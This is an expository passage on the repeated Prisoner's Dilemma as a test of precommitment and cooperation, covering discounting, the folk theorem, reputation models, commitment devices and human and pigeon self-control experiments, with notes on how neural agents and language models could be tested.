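# Repeated games as tests of precommitment and cooperation in neural agents

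## Self-control, precommitment and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Psychologists noticed that this resembles a problem of self-control, in which a person has to give up something good now for something better later. In *Simulation of Self-Control through Precommitment Behaviour in an Evolutionary System*, Banfield (2006) modelled this with two small neural networks, one far-sighted and one short-sighted, that played the game against each other as two parts of a single brain. Researchers have since had many other kinds of neural network play the same game.

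The number of times an agent cooperates does not by itself show why it cooperates. The agent may be giving up an immediate gain for a larger later one, or it may have restricted its own future choices. It may also cooperate because the payoffs favour cooperation, because its partner punishes defection, or because its training rewarded cooperation directly.

### One round and many

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind one hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). So the game was repeated from the start. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice,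 and confessing counts as defecting.

Banfield gives the game these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

By convention, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (here 2), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (1), P is the punishment for mutual defection (0), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (−1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

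If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates. The column player has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, when both could have had 1 by cooperating. Neither has to guess what the other is thinking, or even know the other's payoffs, to choose defection.

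The iterated game also requires that 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. In the matrix above, players who alternate average 0.5 points each per round, compared with 1 for players who always cooperate. If T were 4, the alternating players would average 1.5, so a low rate of cooperation might then indicate that they were coordinating well.

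Only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round. Over many rounds, players add up their payoffs, so the sizes matter too. With the numbers above, defecting instead of cooperating always gives a player 1 more point and the other player 2 fewer. Another matrix with the same order could make the gain from defecting ten times as large. Comparing cooperation rates from two studies therefore means little without also comparing their payoffs.

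Repetition also gives each player a history to respond to, so a strategy in the iterated game is a rule for choosing the next move based on all the moves so far. The best-known is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against Tit-for-Tat, a player who always cooperates earns 10 points, while one who always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. Cooperation is the far-sighted choice only with some partners, since always cooperating with one who always defects earns −10 over the same ten rounds.

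Cooperation also depends on how much the player cares about later rounds and how likely those rounds are. In the standard version, neither player knows which round will be the last, because nobody can punish a defection in the final round. Robert Aumann, a mathematician who shared the 2005 economics prize, showed that cooperation is often an equilibrium of a repeated game, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. According to the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), this can hold even between parties with strong short-run conflicts of interest.

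### Why preferences reverse

In psychology, a standard self-control problem is a choice between a smaller-sooner reward and a larger-later one. Self-control means choosing the larger-later reward when the smaller-sooner one is available. Banfield's example is a student who values good grades over going to the pub at the start of the year, but prefers the pub on the evening of an invitation.

To explain the switch one needs a discount function, which gives the present value v of a reward of size V that will arrive after a delay d. Two functions are common:

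- hyperbolic: v = V / (1 + kd)
- exponential: v = V · exp(−kd)

In both, k sets how steeply value falls with delay, and k = 0 means no discounting at all.

Take k = 1 per day and a choice between 50 units of money on some date and 100 units three days after it. A hyperbolic discounter values the pair like this:

| When the agent looks at the pair | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
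| Ten days before the 50 is due | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Two days before | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| On the day | 50 | 25 |

Ten days before the smaller reward of 50 is due, the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward of 100. Its preference reverses two days before the smaller reward is due, and on the day it takes the 50. The rewards and the time between them stay the same throughout.

An exponential discounter, however impatient, never reverses its preference as the rewards get closer. The value of the 100 divided by the value of the 50 is 100·exp(−k(d + 3)) / (50·exp(−kd)), which simplifies to 2·exp(−3k) and so does not depend on the delay d. With k = 1 the ratio is about 0.1, so the agent prefers the 50 both ten days ahead and on the day. With k = 0.1 the ratio is about 1.5, and the agent prefers the 100 throughout.

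The exponential and hyperbolic functions differ in how fast a reward loses value at each delay. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives the proportional rate of loss as a constant k for the exponential function and k/(1 + kd) for the hyperbolic one, where d is the delay. At k = 1, the hyperbolic rate is 1 per day for an immediate reward and about 0.09 per day for a reward ten days away. Three extra days of waiting therefore reduce the value of an immediate reward by a much larger proportion than that of a reward ten days away.

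People and animals seem to discount in roughly this way. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) report that measured discount curves are steeper than exponential at short delays and shallower at long ones. They add that preferences can reverse even if the curve is not an exact hyperbola. A reversal is weak evidence for any particular curve. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that exponential discounting can also produce one if the smaller reward has a higher k than the larger. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has proposed an account without such a curve, in which people compare the options using a list of rules. The argument above assumes one discount function and one k for all of an agent's rewards.

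### Binding oneself and moving others

Precommitment means acting now to remove or penalise an option that one would otherwise choose later. For example, someone who expects to want more sleep in the morning might put the alarm clock across the room at night, so that they have to get up to turn it off.

In the 50-or-100 example, a hyperbolic discounter who foresees ten days ahead that it will take the 50 expects an outcome it currently values at 4.5 instead of 7.1. It should be willing to give up as much as 2.6 to put the 50 out of reach. A penalty could also work. When the 50 becomes available, the discounter values it at 50 and the 100 at only 25, so an immediate penalty of more than 25 for taking the smaller reward reverses the choice. Alcoholics who take Antabuse, a drug that makes drinking painful, rely on this sort of penalty. An exponential discounter would give up nothing for either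 arrangement, because it expects its later self to keep to its current preference.

The example assumes foresight, but it is unclear how much foresight precommitment needs. Kurth-Nelson and Redish leave open the possibility that an animal learns to take the restricted path from the rewards alone, without foreseeing that it would otherwise give in. This matters for neural networks because their choices may look like planning but result only from past reward.

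Precommitment also differs from willpower. *Restricting Temptations* tested the two separately. In its willpower task, the smaller-sooner reward stayed available for the whole wait, while in its precommitment task, participants decided beforehand whether to remove it. The ordinary iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is like the willpower task because an agent can defect in every round and no move removes that option. However often an agent cooperates in that game, it has not precommitted. To test for precommitment, an experimenter has to add a move that restricts later moves and see whether the agent takes it.

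Game theorists use the word commitment for something that looks similar but has a different purpose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Any price above $16,000 would then leave the buyer with a loss, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer gives up flexibility without gaining any bargaining power.

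An alarm clock can bind a person's later self without anyone else knowing about it, while a strategic bet is meant to change what another player does. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as one that helps people carry out their own plans and has no strategic purpose towards others, which excludes a doomsday machine that deters attack. The two ideas share a history. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls moving on from bargaining to apply the same strategy of self-commitment to "problems of self-management". Banfield uses "precommitment" for conflicts inside one person, but borrows from game theory the requirement that it be irrevocable.

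Bryan and colleagues hold that the terms of an arrangement are not enough to show whether it is a commitment device. Somebody who buys a single chocolate bar instead of a box may be guarding against temptation or may just want one bar, so an observer has to consider the motive as well as the choice. Banfield's thesis takes nearly the opposite view of self-control and treats a dieter's refusal of a cake as what matters, whether it came from resolve or lack of appetite. This is convenient for simulation, where moves can be counted. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that resisted temptation from one that was never tempted, which is what one would like to find out about neural networks.

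### Cooperating with a future self

The psychologist Howard Rachlin proposed that cooperation is to defection as self-control is to impulsiveness. On this view, a person who resists temptation is cooperating with their future self, and one who gives in is defecting against it. *Social Cooperation and Self‐control* (Foxall and Rachlin, 2016) describes cooperation and self-control as coherent patterns of choice, rather than separate decisions that each favour whatever is worth more at the moment.

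Expectations affect self-control and cooperation in similar ways. A dieter who is sure they will eat cake tomorrow has little reason to refuse it today, and a player who is sure the other will defect has little reason to cooperate. Rachlin and colleagues tested this idea on people with one-player and two-player games. Self-control seen as a pattern of choices also resembles the iterated game more closely than a single choice between 50 and 100 does, because a diet, like a long run of cooperation, consists of many small choices that each achieve little.

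The comparison is weaker in other respects. Another player has their own payoffs and can retaliate, whereas tomorrow's self has to live with what today's self did and cannot punish it. An agent that cooperates only because its partner retaliates has learned something about the partner, and it might do badly at a self-control problem where nobody retaliates. The comparison fails in a single round with no future, because a player who cooperates there gives up a point and gets no later reward for it.

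### What counts as a neural agent

A neural agent here is any player whose moves come from an artificial neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Some are small networks that start untrained and learn only from the game's payoffs. Others are larger networks that learn by reinforcement in more complex simulated worlds, where cooperating may take a series of actions. The most recent are large language models, which receive the rules and the history of play as text and respond with a move.

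Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe a common form, temporal-difference learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each situation, or state. A state's value is the total discounted reward expected from that point on. After each step, the agent adds the reward it has just received to γ times the estimated value of the new state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It then moves its estimate for the previous state a little way towards that sum. For example, if the old estimate is 8, the reward is 1, the new state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the sum is 10, so the error is 2. An agent that corrects a tenth of its error at each step raises its estimate to 8.2. Over many rounds, it comes to favour actions that lead to high-value states.

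An agent that multiplies future rewards by the same factor γ for every step of delay discounts exponentially. Offered 50 now or 100 three steps later, it waits if γ is above about 0.79 and takes the 50 if γ is below that. Adding the same delay to both rewards does not change its choice. Such an agent can learn to cooperate in a repeated game and can look very patient. But its preference does not reverse as the rewards get closer, so it has no need to precommit to guard against such a reversal unless its designers have it discount in some other way.

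Language models raise a different difficulty because they are first trained on enormous amounts of text, and much has been written about the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2025 Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results. A model that opens with cooperation and then answers defection with defection may be weighing later rounds against the present one, or it may be repeating what it has read about Tit-for-Tat. Experimenters also do not usually set a discount factor for the model's play, but they can state the chance of another round in the prompt and check whether the model cooperates more when that chance is higher.

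## What theory says about repetition and commitment

### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose that two players cooperate in every round, and that each will defect for ever once the other has defected. A player who goes on cooperating earns R every round. With a discount factor of δ, that income is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once. The other player then always defects, so the best reply is to defect too and earn P from then on, which makes the whole course worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

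R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In Banfield's matrix, T is 2, R is 1 and P is 0, so the threshold for δ is 1/2. A player with δ = 0.6 values permanent cooperation at 2.5 and defection at 2, so it should cooperate. At δ = 0.4 the values are 1.67 and 2, so the player should defect.

The same formula works if δ is the chance that another round follows. A continuation probability of 1/2 means a game of two rounds on average, so the game needn't be long. If players are impatient and the game may also stop, the effective δ is the discount factor times the continuation probability. A player with a discount factor of 0.8 in a game that continues with probability 0.6 has an effective δ of 0.48, which is just too low.

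Small changes in the payoffs move the threshold: raising T from 2 to 2.5 lifts it to 0.6, and raising P from 0 to 0.5 lifts it to 0.67. The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula because neither player expects to be exploited while both keep to the arrangement. S matters when a player is unsure of the partner. If the partner follows the same rule with probability p and otherwise always defects, then with Banfield's payoffs, opening with cooperation is worthwhile only if p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. That is two thirds for a player with δ = 0.6 but one ninth for a player with δ = 0.9. If S were −3 instead of −1, the second player would need p to be at least 0.27. So even a patient agent can defect if it thinks its partner is likely to defect.

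A threat must also be credible, meaning that the player would carry it out. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Tit-for-Tat's threat to copy every defection may not be. If one of two cooperating Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake and the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other from then on. With δ = 0.9, that future is worth about 5.8 points to the retaliator, while overlooking the mistake restores mutual cooperation, worth 10. A patient player would therefore rather forgive, so the threat isn't credible unless something forces the player to carry it out.

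### Too many equilibria

Threats can sustain a great many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. This general result is called the folk theorem, and *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version of it. Each player can secure some minimum payoff however hostile the other is. In Banfield's matrix this minimum is 0, since a player who always defects never gets less. If some pattern of moves would give each player an average payoff above this minimum, and both players are patient enough, then the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs, supported by credible threats.

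Some of these equilibria look odd. For example, the players can take turns exploiting each other, although this pays both of them less than cooperating. In another equilibrium, one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every third, so the defector averages 1.33 points and the cooperator 0.33. The cooperator accepts this because any deviation would trigger permanent defection and lower its average to 0. Both players defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

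This makes it hard to say what an agent in a repeated game should do. An agent with δ = 0.95 that always defects against another that always defects is playing a best response, so its defection is not evidence of impatience. A cooperation rate of 67 per cent could come from an agent that has learned poorly or from the player with the higher payoff in the asymmetric equilibrium above.

The theory is more useful for comparisons. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin give as an example, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, and many others appear as soon as δ reaches 1/2. An agent that cooperates as much at δ = 0.3 as at 0.9 is probably not responding to the future. For a more specific prediction, an experimenter can fix the partner's strategy and compare the agent's play with the best reply. With Banfield's payoffs, the best reply to a program that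 plays Tit-for-Tat is to cooperate always if δ is above 1/2 and to defect always if it is below.

### A known last round

The argument for cooperation so far requires that no round is certain to be the last. Suppose instead that both players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, nobody can retaliate later, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and since nothing they do then will affect the tenth, they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. It also applies to a game of a thousand rounds, where, with Banfield's payoffs, it leaves each player with 0 instead of 1,000.

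People who play such games in experiments often cooperate for a good part of them. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that selfish players could rationally do so if they had a slight doubt about each other. In their main model, the column player thinks there is a small probability q that the row player is able to play only Tit-for-Tat. In fact Row is an ordinary selfish player. The argument runs as follows, with Banfield's payoffs put in:

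1. If Row ever makes a move that Tit-for-Tat would not make, Column learns that Row is an ordinary player. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both earn 0 from there on. Row therefore gets at most 2 points by defecting first.
2. Column can try cooperating until Row defects. With n rounds left, this earns n points if Row really is a Tit-for-Tat player and no worse than −1 if not, so Column can expect more than qn − 1. However small q is, this grows with n.
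3. By imitating Tit-for-Tat, Row ends up within 3 points of whatever Column gets. Row's prospects from imitation therefore grow with n too, and with enough rounds left they exceed the 2 points from defecting.

Row is certain to imitate Tit-for-Tat while more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain, and may continue for longer. That is 82 rounds if Column's doubt is 10 per cent, and 802 if it is 1 per cent. The maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on q and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on for one player without hurting the other, nobody defects while more than 8/q + 3 rounds remain. So with a 10 per cent doubt, the players in a game of 1,000 rounds cooperate for at least the first 917. With the same doubt, the formula does not guarantee any cooperation in a game of 50 rounds, although Kreps and colleagues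 point out that cooperation could last much longer than their loose bounds imply.

Kreps and colleagues also considered a case in which Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, but Row is not certain that Column knows. Row still imitates Tit-for-Tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column acts deceived because that gives Column a higher payoff. Uncertainty about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

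The outcome depends heavily on the kind of doubt, however. Suppose Column suspects that Row prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only Row is in doubt in this way, both players still defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can obtain any outcome the folk theorem allows in an infinite game by choosing the right irrational type, even with an arbitrarily small probability. The reputation model therefore makes a definite prediction only when there are grounds for choosing one type of partner. Tit-for-Tat is a reasonable choice, and the model seemed to predict behaviour well when Andreoni and Miller tested it experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

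It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether a player is a true Tit-for-Tat player or an ordinary player protecting a reputation until the game is nearly over. If the partner cooperated in the second-to-last round, the true Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in the last round, while the ordinary player defects.

### Gaining by losing an option

In his work on bargaining, Schelling argued that having more options can hurt someone who deals with others, because they respond to what they expect that person to do. More options never hurt a person who decides alone and whose preferences don't change. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) takes up Schelling's idea by way of the economist Robert Frank and illustrates it with two short games.

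In one version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide 4 euros in whole euros, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will take 1 euro over nothing, so the proposer has no reason to offer more than 1. But if the responder can't accept less than 2, and the proposer knows it, the proposer's best offer is 2. The responder gains a euro by being unable to accept 1, even though the game isn't repeated and neither player has become kinder.

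The responder's gain there comes out of the proposer's share, whereas in the trust game both players can gain. The first player has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to the second, which doubles them to 6. The second player then decides how much to return. If the second is free to keep all 6, the first sends nothing, and they end with 3 and 0. If the second is known to be committed to returning 4, the first sends the money, and they end with 4 and 2.

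In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of a commitment depends on what the player commits to. If the row player gives up the option of defecting and shows the column player that it has done so, then with Banfield's payoffs Column gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Column therefore defects, and Row gets −1. Without the commitment, both would have defected and Row would have received 0. Committing unconditionally to cooperate leaves Row worse off because defecting was already Column's best move, and the commitment gives Column no reason to change it.

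A conditional commitment does give a reason. It is easiest to see when one player moves first, as in an example of David Hume's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of the farmer's dilemma. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. The first helper foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. With the payoffs of the matrix, Player One moves first and Player Two would defect after either move, so One defects and both get 0. Suppose now that Two can bind itself, in full view, to a rule for answering One's move:

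| Two's binding rule | One's best move | One earns | Two earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever One does | Defect | 2 | −1 |
| Defect whatever One does | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Copy One's move | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of One's move | Defect | 2 | −1 |

Copying the other player's move is the only rule that benefits player Two. It works because Two can then neither exploit a cooperator nor be exploited by a defector.

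When players move at the same time, conditional rules may not determine a single outcome. If both players promise to copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the promises. If one promises to copy and the other to do the opposite, no pair of moves is. A contract can avoid this problem by binding both players to cooperate if both sign and leaving both free if either refuses. If both sign, each gets 1. Otherwise, both are free to defect and get 0. Signing is never worse than refusing and sometimes better, so the contract makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a single round, although both refusing is also an equilibrium.

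All of this assumes that the commitment holds. After One has cooperated, Two would get 2 by breaking its rule and 1 by keeping it. This raises the question, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of why One should expect Two to act on a stated intention when Two would gain by ignoring it. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that someone who only seemed committed would have an advantage over those who really were. But they argue from people's behaviour that evolution has found some way round this problem, for instance by making people prefer to turn down an unfair offer. Software can get round it more directly. The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work the encyclopedia describes, treats a player as a program that other programs may read and run. A conditional strategy is then a fixed part of the player, which the partner can inspect before moving.

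### Bargaining as a contrast

Bargaining games also reward patience, and Banfield's networks played one as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who have to divide a pie of size 1. They take turns to propose a split, and a rejected offer costs them time. If the players discount by δ1 and δ2 per turn, the first proposer's equilibrium share is

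(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

To derive the formula, let x be Player 1's share when Player 1 proposes, and y be Player 2's share when Player 2 proposes. Player 2 can get y by waiting a turn, which is worth δ2y now, so Player 1 offers that amount and keeps x = 1 − δ2y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, Player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71 per cent of the pie. Swapping the discount factors gives Player 1 about 36 per cent. If both players have δ = 0.9, they split the pie about 53 to 47 in favour of whoever proposes first.

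A player's share here depends on how patient they are relative to their opponent. But the game ends when the players agree on the first offer, so they have no later round in which to return a favour or punish a bad turn. The rules also enforce the agreed split, so neither player has a promise to keep or break. An agent could therefore play this game very well and still always defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

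Even as a measure of patience, the share is reliable only if the players cannot commit themselves. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round of offers, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of rounds grows and the cost shrinks, the advantage passes to the second player. With δ = 0.9, the first proposer then gets 47 per cent and the second player 53, although both are as patient as before.

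### Why cooperation does not identify commitment

Suppose two agents each cooperate in every round with a partner that plays Tit-for-Tat. One has signed a contract that makes defection impossible, while the other is free to defect but has δ = 0.9, so defecting would leave it worse off. Both have a cooperation rate of 100 per cent and earn 1 point a round. An observer who sees only their moves cannot tell which of them is committed.

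Repetition can sustain cooperation without commitment. In the farmer's dilemma, Player Two had to bind itself to copying Player One before Player One would cooperate. In a repeated game, an unbound player can give its partner the same incentive by responding to each move in the next round, as long as the partner cares enough about that round. So to test for commitment in a repeated game, a researcher first has to remove the influence of future rounds on current choices.

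One way to distinguish commitment from fear of retaliation is to announce the last round, or to play only one. An agent bound by a contract still cooperates in that round, while an agent without one should defect. If the agent without a contract cooperates anyway, that would suggest fear of retaliation wasn't the whole explanation, but it wouldn't establish commitment. The agent might value its partner's payoff, or it might have learned to cooperate in long games and be unable to tell that this one is different.

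An experimenter learns more by offering a binding option and varying who can see the choice, and researchers have begun to make such offers to artificial agents. An agent may accept in order to influence a partner who will see the choice before moving. That motive disappears if the partner will never know, so an agent that still gives up some of its payoff to restrict itself may be guarding against its own later choices. This interpretation requires that the agent understands the offer and hasn't just learned to accept any contract.

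### When cooperation is a self-control problem

Rachlin's comparison between cooperating with others and cooperating with one's future self works well in one case. An agent plays a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. The agent has a discount factor of 0.6 per round and also halves the value of any reward that isn't immediate. Some time before the game starts, every reward is still in the future, so the agent halves them all. It prefers cooperating, worth 2.5 points before halving, to defecting, worth 2. When the first round arrives, the first payoff counts in full. Cooperating is now worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects, against its earlier preference. It would therefore have a reason to bind itself in advance, even if its partner never found out.

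Rachlin claimed that "there is no essential difference between self-control and altruism". In *Learning to cooperate*, Danielson (2002) objected that dilemmas reduce to problems of self-control only when they are repeated and the partner reciprocates. Danielson tested the claim on a very simple learner that tries two alternatives and then keeps choosing the one with the higher reward.

The learner first faced a one-player problem of a kind that psychologists call the primrose path. Option Y gave 10 points. Option X gave 11 at first, but each choice of X lowered the reward for each of the next five choices by one point. A learner that compared single choices settled on X. A learner that had to choose in blocks, such as five Xs or five Ys in a row, could discover that Y was better. It failed with blocks of three, just succeeded with blocks of five and succeeded easily with blocks of six.

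The results were similar against Tit-for-Tat in a 40-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner that compared single moves learned to defect, and the one that compared blocks of moves learned to cooperate. Banfield's payoffs explain why. While Tit-for-Tat is cooperating, a single defection earns 2 and a single cooperation earns 1, but three defections in a row earn 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, while three cooperations earn 3. Longer blocks have a drawback, since the learner must defect for a whole block to find out how little that earns. In Danielson's simulation, performance rose as blocks lengthened to three moves and then fell.

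The parallel ended when Danielson changed the learner's partner. The learner correctly learned to defect against a partner that always defects. When it played another learner of its own kind, the outcome depended on chance. About half the time, both happened to try cooperation at once and stayed with it. Otherwise one tried cooperation while the other tried defection, and both learned to defect. They never learned to reciprocate. Looking at choices in larger blocks was enough to solve the primrose path, but it did not reliably produce cooperation between two learners.

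Rachlin agreed that reciprocity was extremely important, but replied that people also cooperate where nobody can reciprocate. They vote in national elections, and some carry a sweet wrapper for blocks until they find a bin. In Rachlin's view, such acts belong to a pattern that a person values as a whole and brings into the laboratory. This may well be true of people, but it is much less help in explaining a small network trained only on the game, because the network has no other experience for the pattern to come from.

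Danielson's objection seems right for such agents, and it suggests a way to test any claim that an agent cooperates out of self-control. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player earns 2 a round by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so cooperating never brings a larger reward later. A far-sighted, selfish agent should therefore defect against this partner but cooperate with Tit-for-Tat. If an agent cooperates equally with both, something other than self-control explains its behaviour.

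The objection has less force if both players are parts of one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Kavka in which the players are two sides of someone choosing a snack. The health-conscious side most wants a granola bar, the taste-conscious side most wants chocolate gelato, and both would accept orange sherbet rather than go hungry. If both give way, the person has sherbet. If only one insists, that side gets its favourite, and if both insist, the person buys nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same two sides will meet again over the next snack. Unlike yesterday's self and tomorrow's, they are both present each time, so each can respond to the other's insisting by insisting too.

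## Experiments on people and animals

### Removing a temptation in advance

Pigeons will sometimes restrict their own choices. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered them two seconds of access to grain at once or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the immediate grain. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two alternatives. After a delay of T seconds, the first led to the same choice between the small and the large reward, and the second led to the large reward only. When T was short, the pigeons chose the first alternative and then took the small reward, but when T was long, they chose the second.

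A hyperbolic discount function predicts this switch. With k = 1 per second, the values at the time of the earlier choice are 2/(1 + T) for the small reward and 4/(5 + T) for the large one, which are equal at T = 3 seconds. At T = 1 second, the small reward is worth 1 and the large one 0.67. At T = 10 seconds, the small reward is worth 0.18 and the large one 0.27. An exponential discounter would make the same choice at every T.

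It is less clear that the pigeons foresaw that they would otherwise give in, since they may have learned from the rewards alone which path ended in more grain. A later experiment by the same two researchers, *Commitment using punishment* (1996), let pigeons choose in advance to be punished for taking the small reward, which remained available. Occasionally the pigeons made this commitment and then took the small reward and the punishment anyway.

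*Restricting Temptations* directly compared precommitment with willpower in people. The rewards were erotic pictures, which the male participants had rated beforehand and could enjoy as soon as they appeared. A mildly attractive picture was available immediately and a more attractive one after a delay. The experiment also had an opt-out task, in which participants could choose to wait but change their minds at any time, and a task in which their first choice was final. All trials lasted equally long, so nobody could reach the next picture sooner by taking the immediate one.

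Many participants in the opt-out task chose to wait and then gave in, especially when the delay was long. When they could precommit, they got the large reward more often than in either the willpower or the opt-out task. This result held in a study of 58 men and in another of about 20, who did the tasks in a brain scanner. The opt-out task is the more useful comparison because its choices differed from those in the precommitment task only in whether they were binding. The scans also suggest that precommitment is more than a strong effort of will. The lateral frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active when participants bound themselves than when they made the same choice without binding. It showed no clear activity while they were resisting temptation.

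More impulsive participants gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 in the two studies. This makes sense, since someone who rarely gives in has little to gain. But part of the correlation comes from how the researchers calculated it. They measured impulsiveness by how often a participant took the small reward in the willpower task, and measured the benefit of precommitment by comparing results in the precommitment task with the average of the other three tasks, including the willpower task. A participant who happened to do badly at the willpower task would therefore score higher on both measures.

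People may also remove a temptation without expecting to give in to it. In *Conquering the inner couch potato* (Studer, Koch and colleagues, 2018), men could have a less attractive picture without effort or earn a better one by squeezing a hand grip several times. In a second task, they had to wait for the better picture instead. On half of the trials, they could remove the less attractive picture beforehand. They often did so, and it helped them obtain the better one.

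Studer and colleagues used the pattern of choices to compare two explanations of precommitment. On the willpower account, people precommit when they expect that they would otherwise choose the small reward. On the motivation account, they precommit when they already prefer the large reward, because having an alternative makes the effort less appealing. Suppose the large reward is worth 8 to someone after allowing for the effort, and the small one is worth 5. That person has no reason to precommit on the willpower account but does on the motivation account, because removing the small reward raises the net appeal of the effort from 3 to 8. If the large reward is worth only 4, the two predictions are reversed for a person with little willpower. The participants' choices fitted the motivation account but not the willpower account. An agent that gives something up to remove an option may therefore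 have no self-control problem of the kind Rachlin and Green had in mind.

### One player or two

The psychologists Jay Brown and Howard Rachlin (1999) devised a game that one person could play as a test of self-control and two people could play as a test of cooperation. Banfield describes it with four boxes, each containing some nickels and a key:

| | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| **Red doors** | 3 nickels, red key | 4 nickels, green key |
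| **Green doors** | 1 nickel, red key | 2 nickels, green key |

The game with one player works as follows:

1. The player starts with a red key, which opens either of the red doors.
2. After choosing a door, the player gives up the key and takes the nickels and the new key from the box.
3. The new key determines whether the player chooses between the red doors or the green doors on the next turn. The experimenter refills the box, and the game continues.

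These are Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Opening a left box counts as cooperating and opening a right box as defecting. The right box always pays 1 nickel more than the left box, but it leads to the green doors, which pay 2 nickels less than the red ones. Over 40 turns, a player who always opens the right box collects 82 nickels. One who always opens the left box collects 120, or 121 by switching to the right box on the last turn.

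In the two-player version, the boxes hold the same payoffs, but the players alternate turns and pass the key between them. A player who opens the right-hand box still gains 1 nickel, but the other player now loses 2. The first player suffers only if the other responds by passing back a green key.

The 20 people who played alone in *The Effects of Reducing Information on a Modified Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Brown and Lovett, 2001) did not do well, cooperating on only 53.75 per cent of 40 turns. They could not have been worried about an unreliable partner. Brown and Lovett point out that playing this game alone is equivalent to playing against Tit-for-Tat.

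Rachlin's explanation was that solitary players, like dieters, see little point in holding out now if they expect to give in later. This fits the boxes less well than a diet, because opening the left box costs 1 nickel and adds 2 on the next turn, whichever box the player opens then. Except on the last turn, opening the left box is therefore worthwhile even for a player who is certain to defect for the rest of the game.

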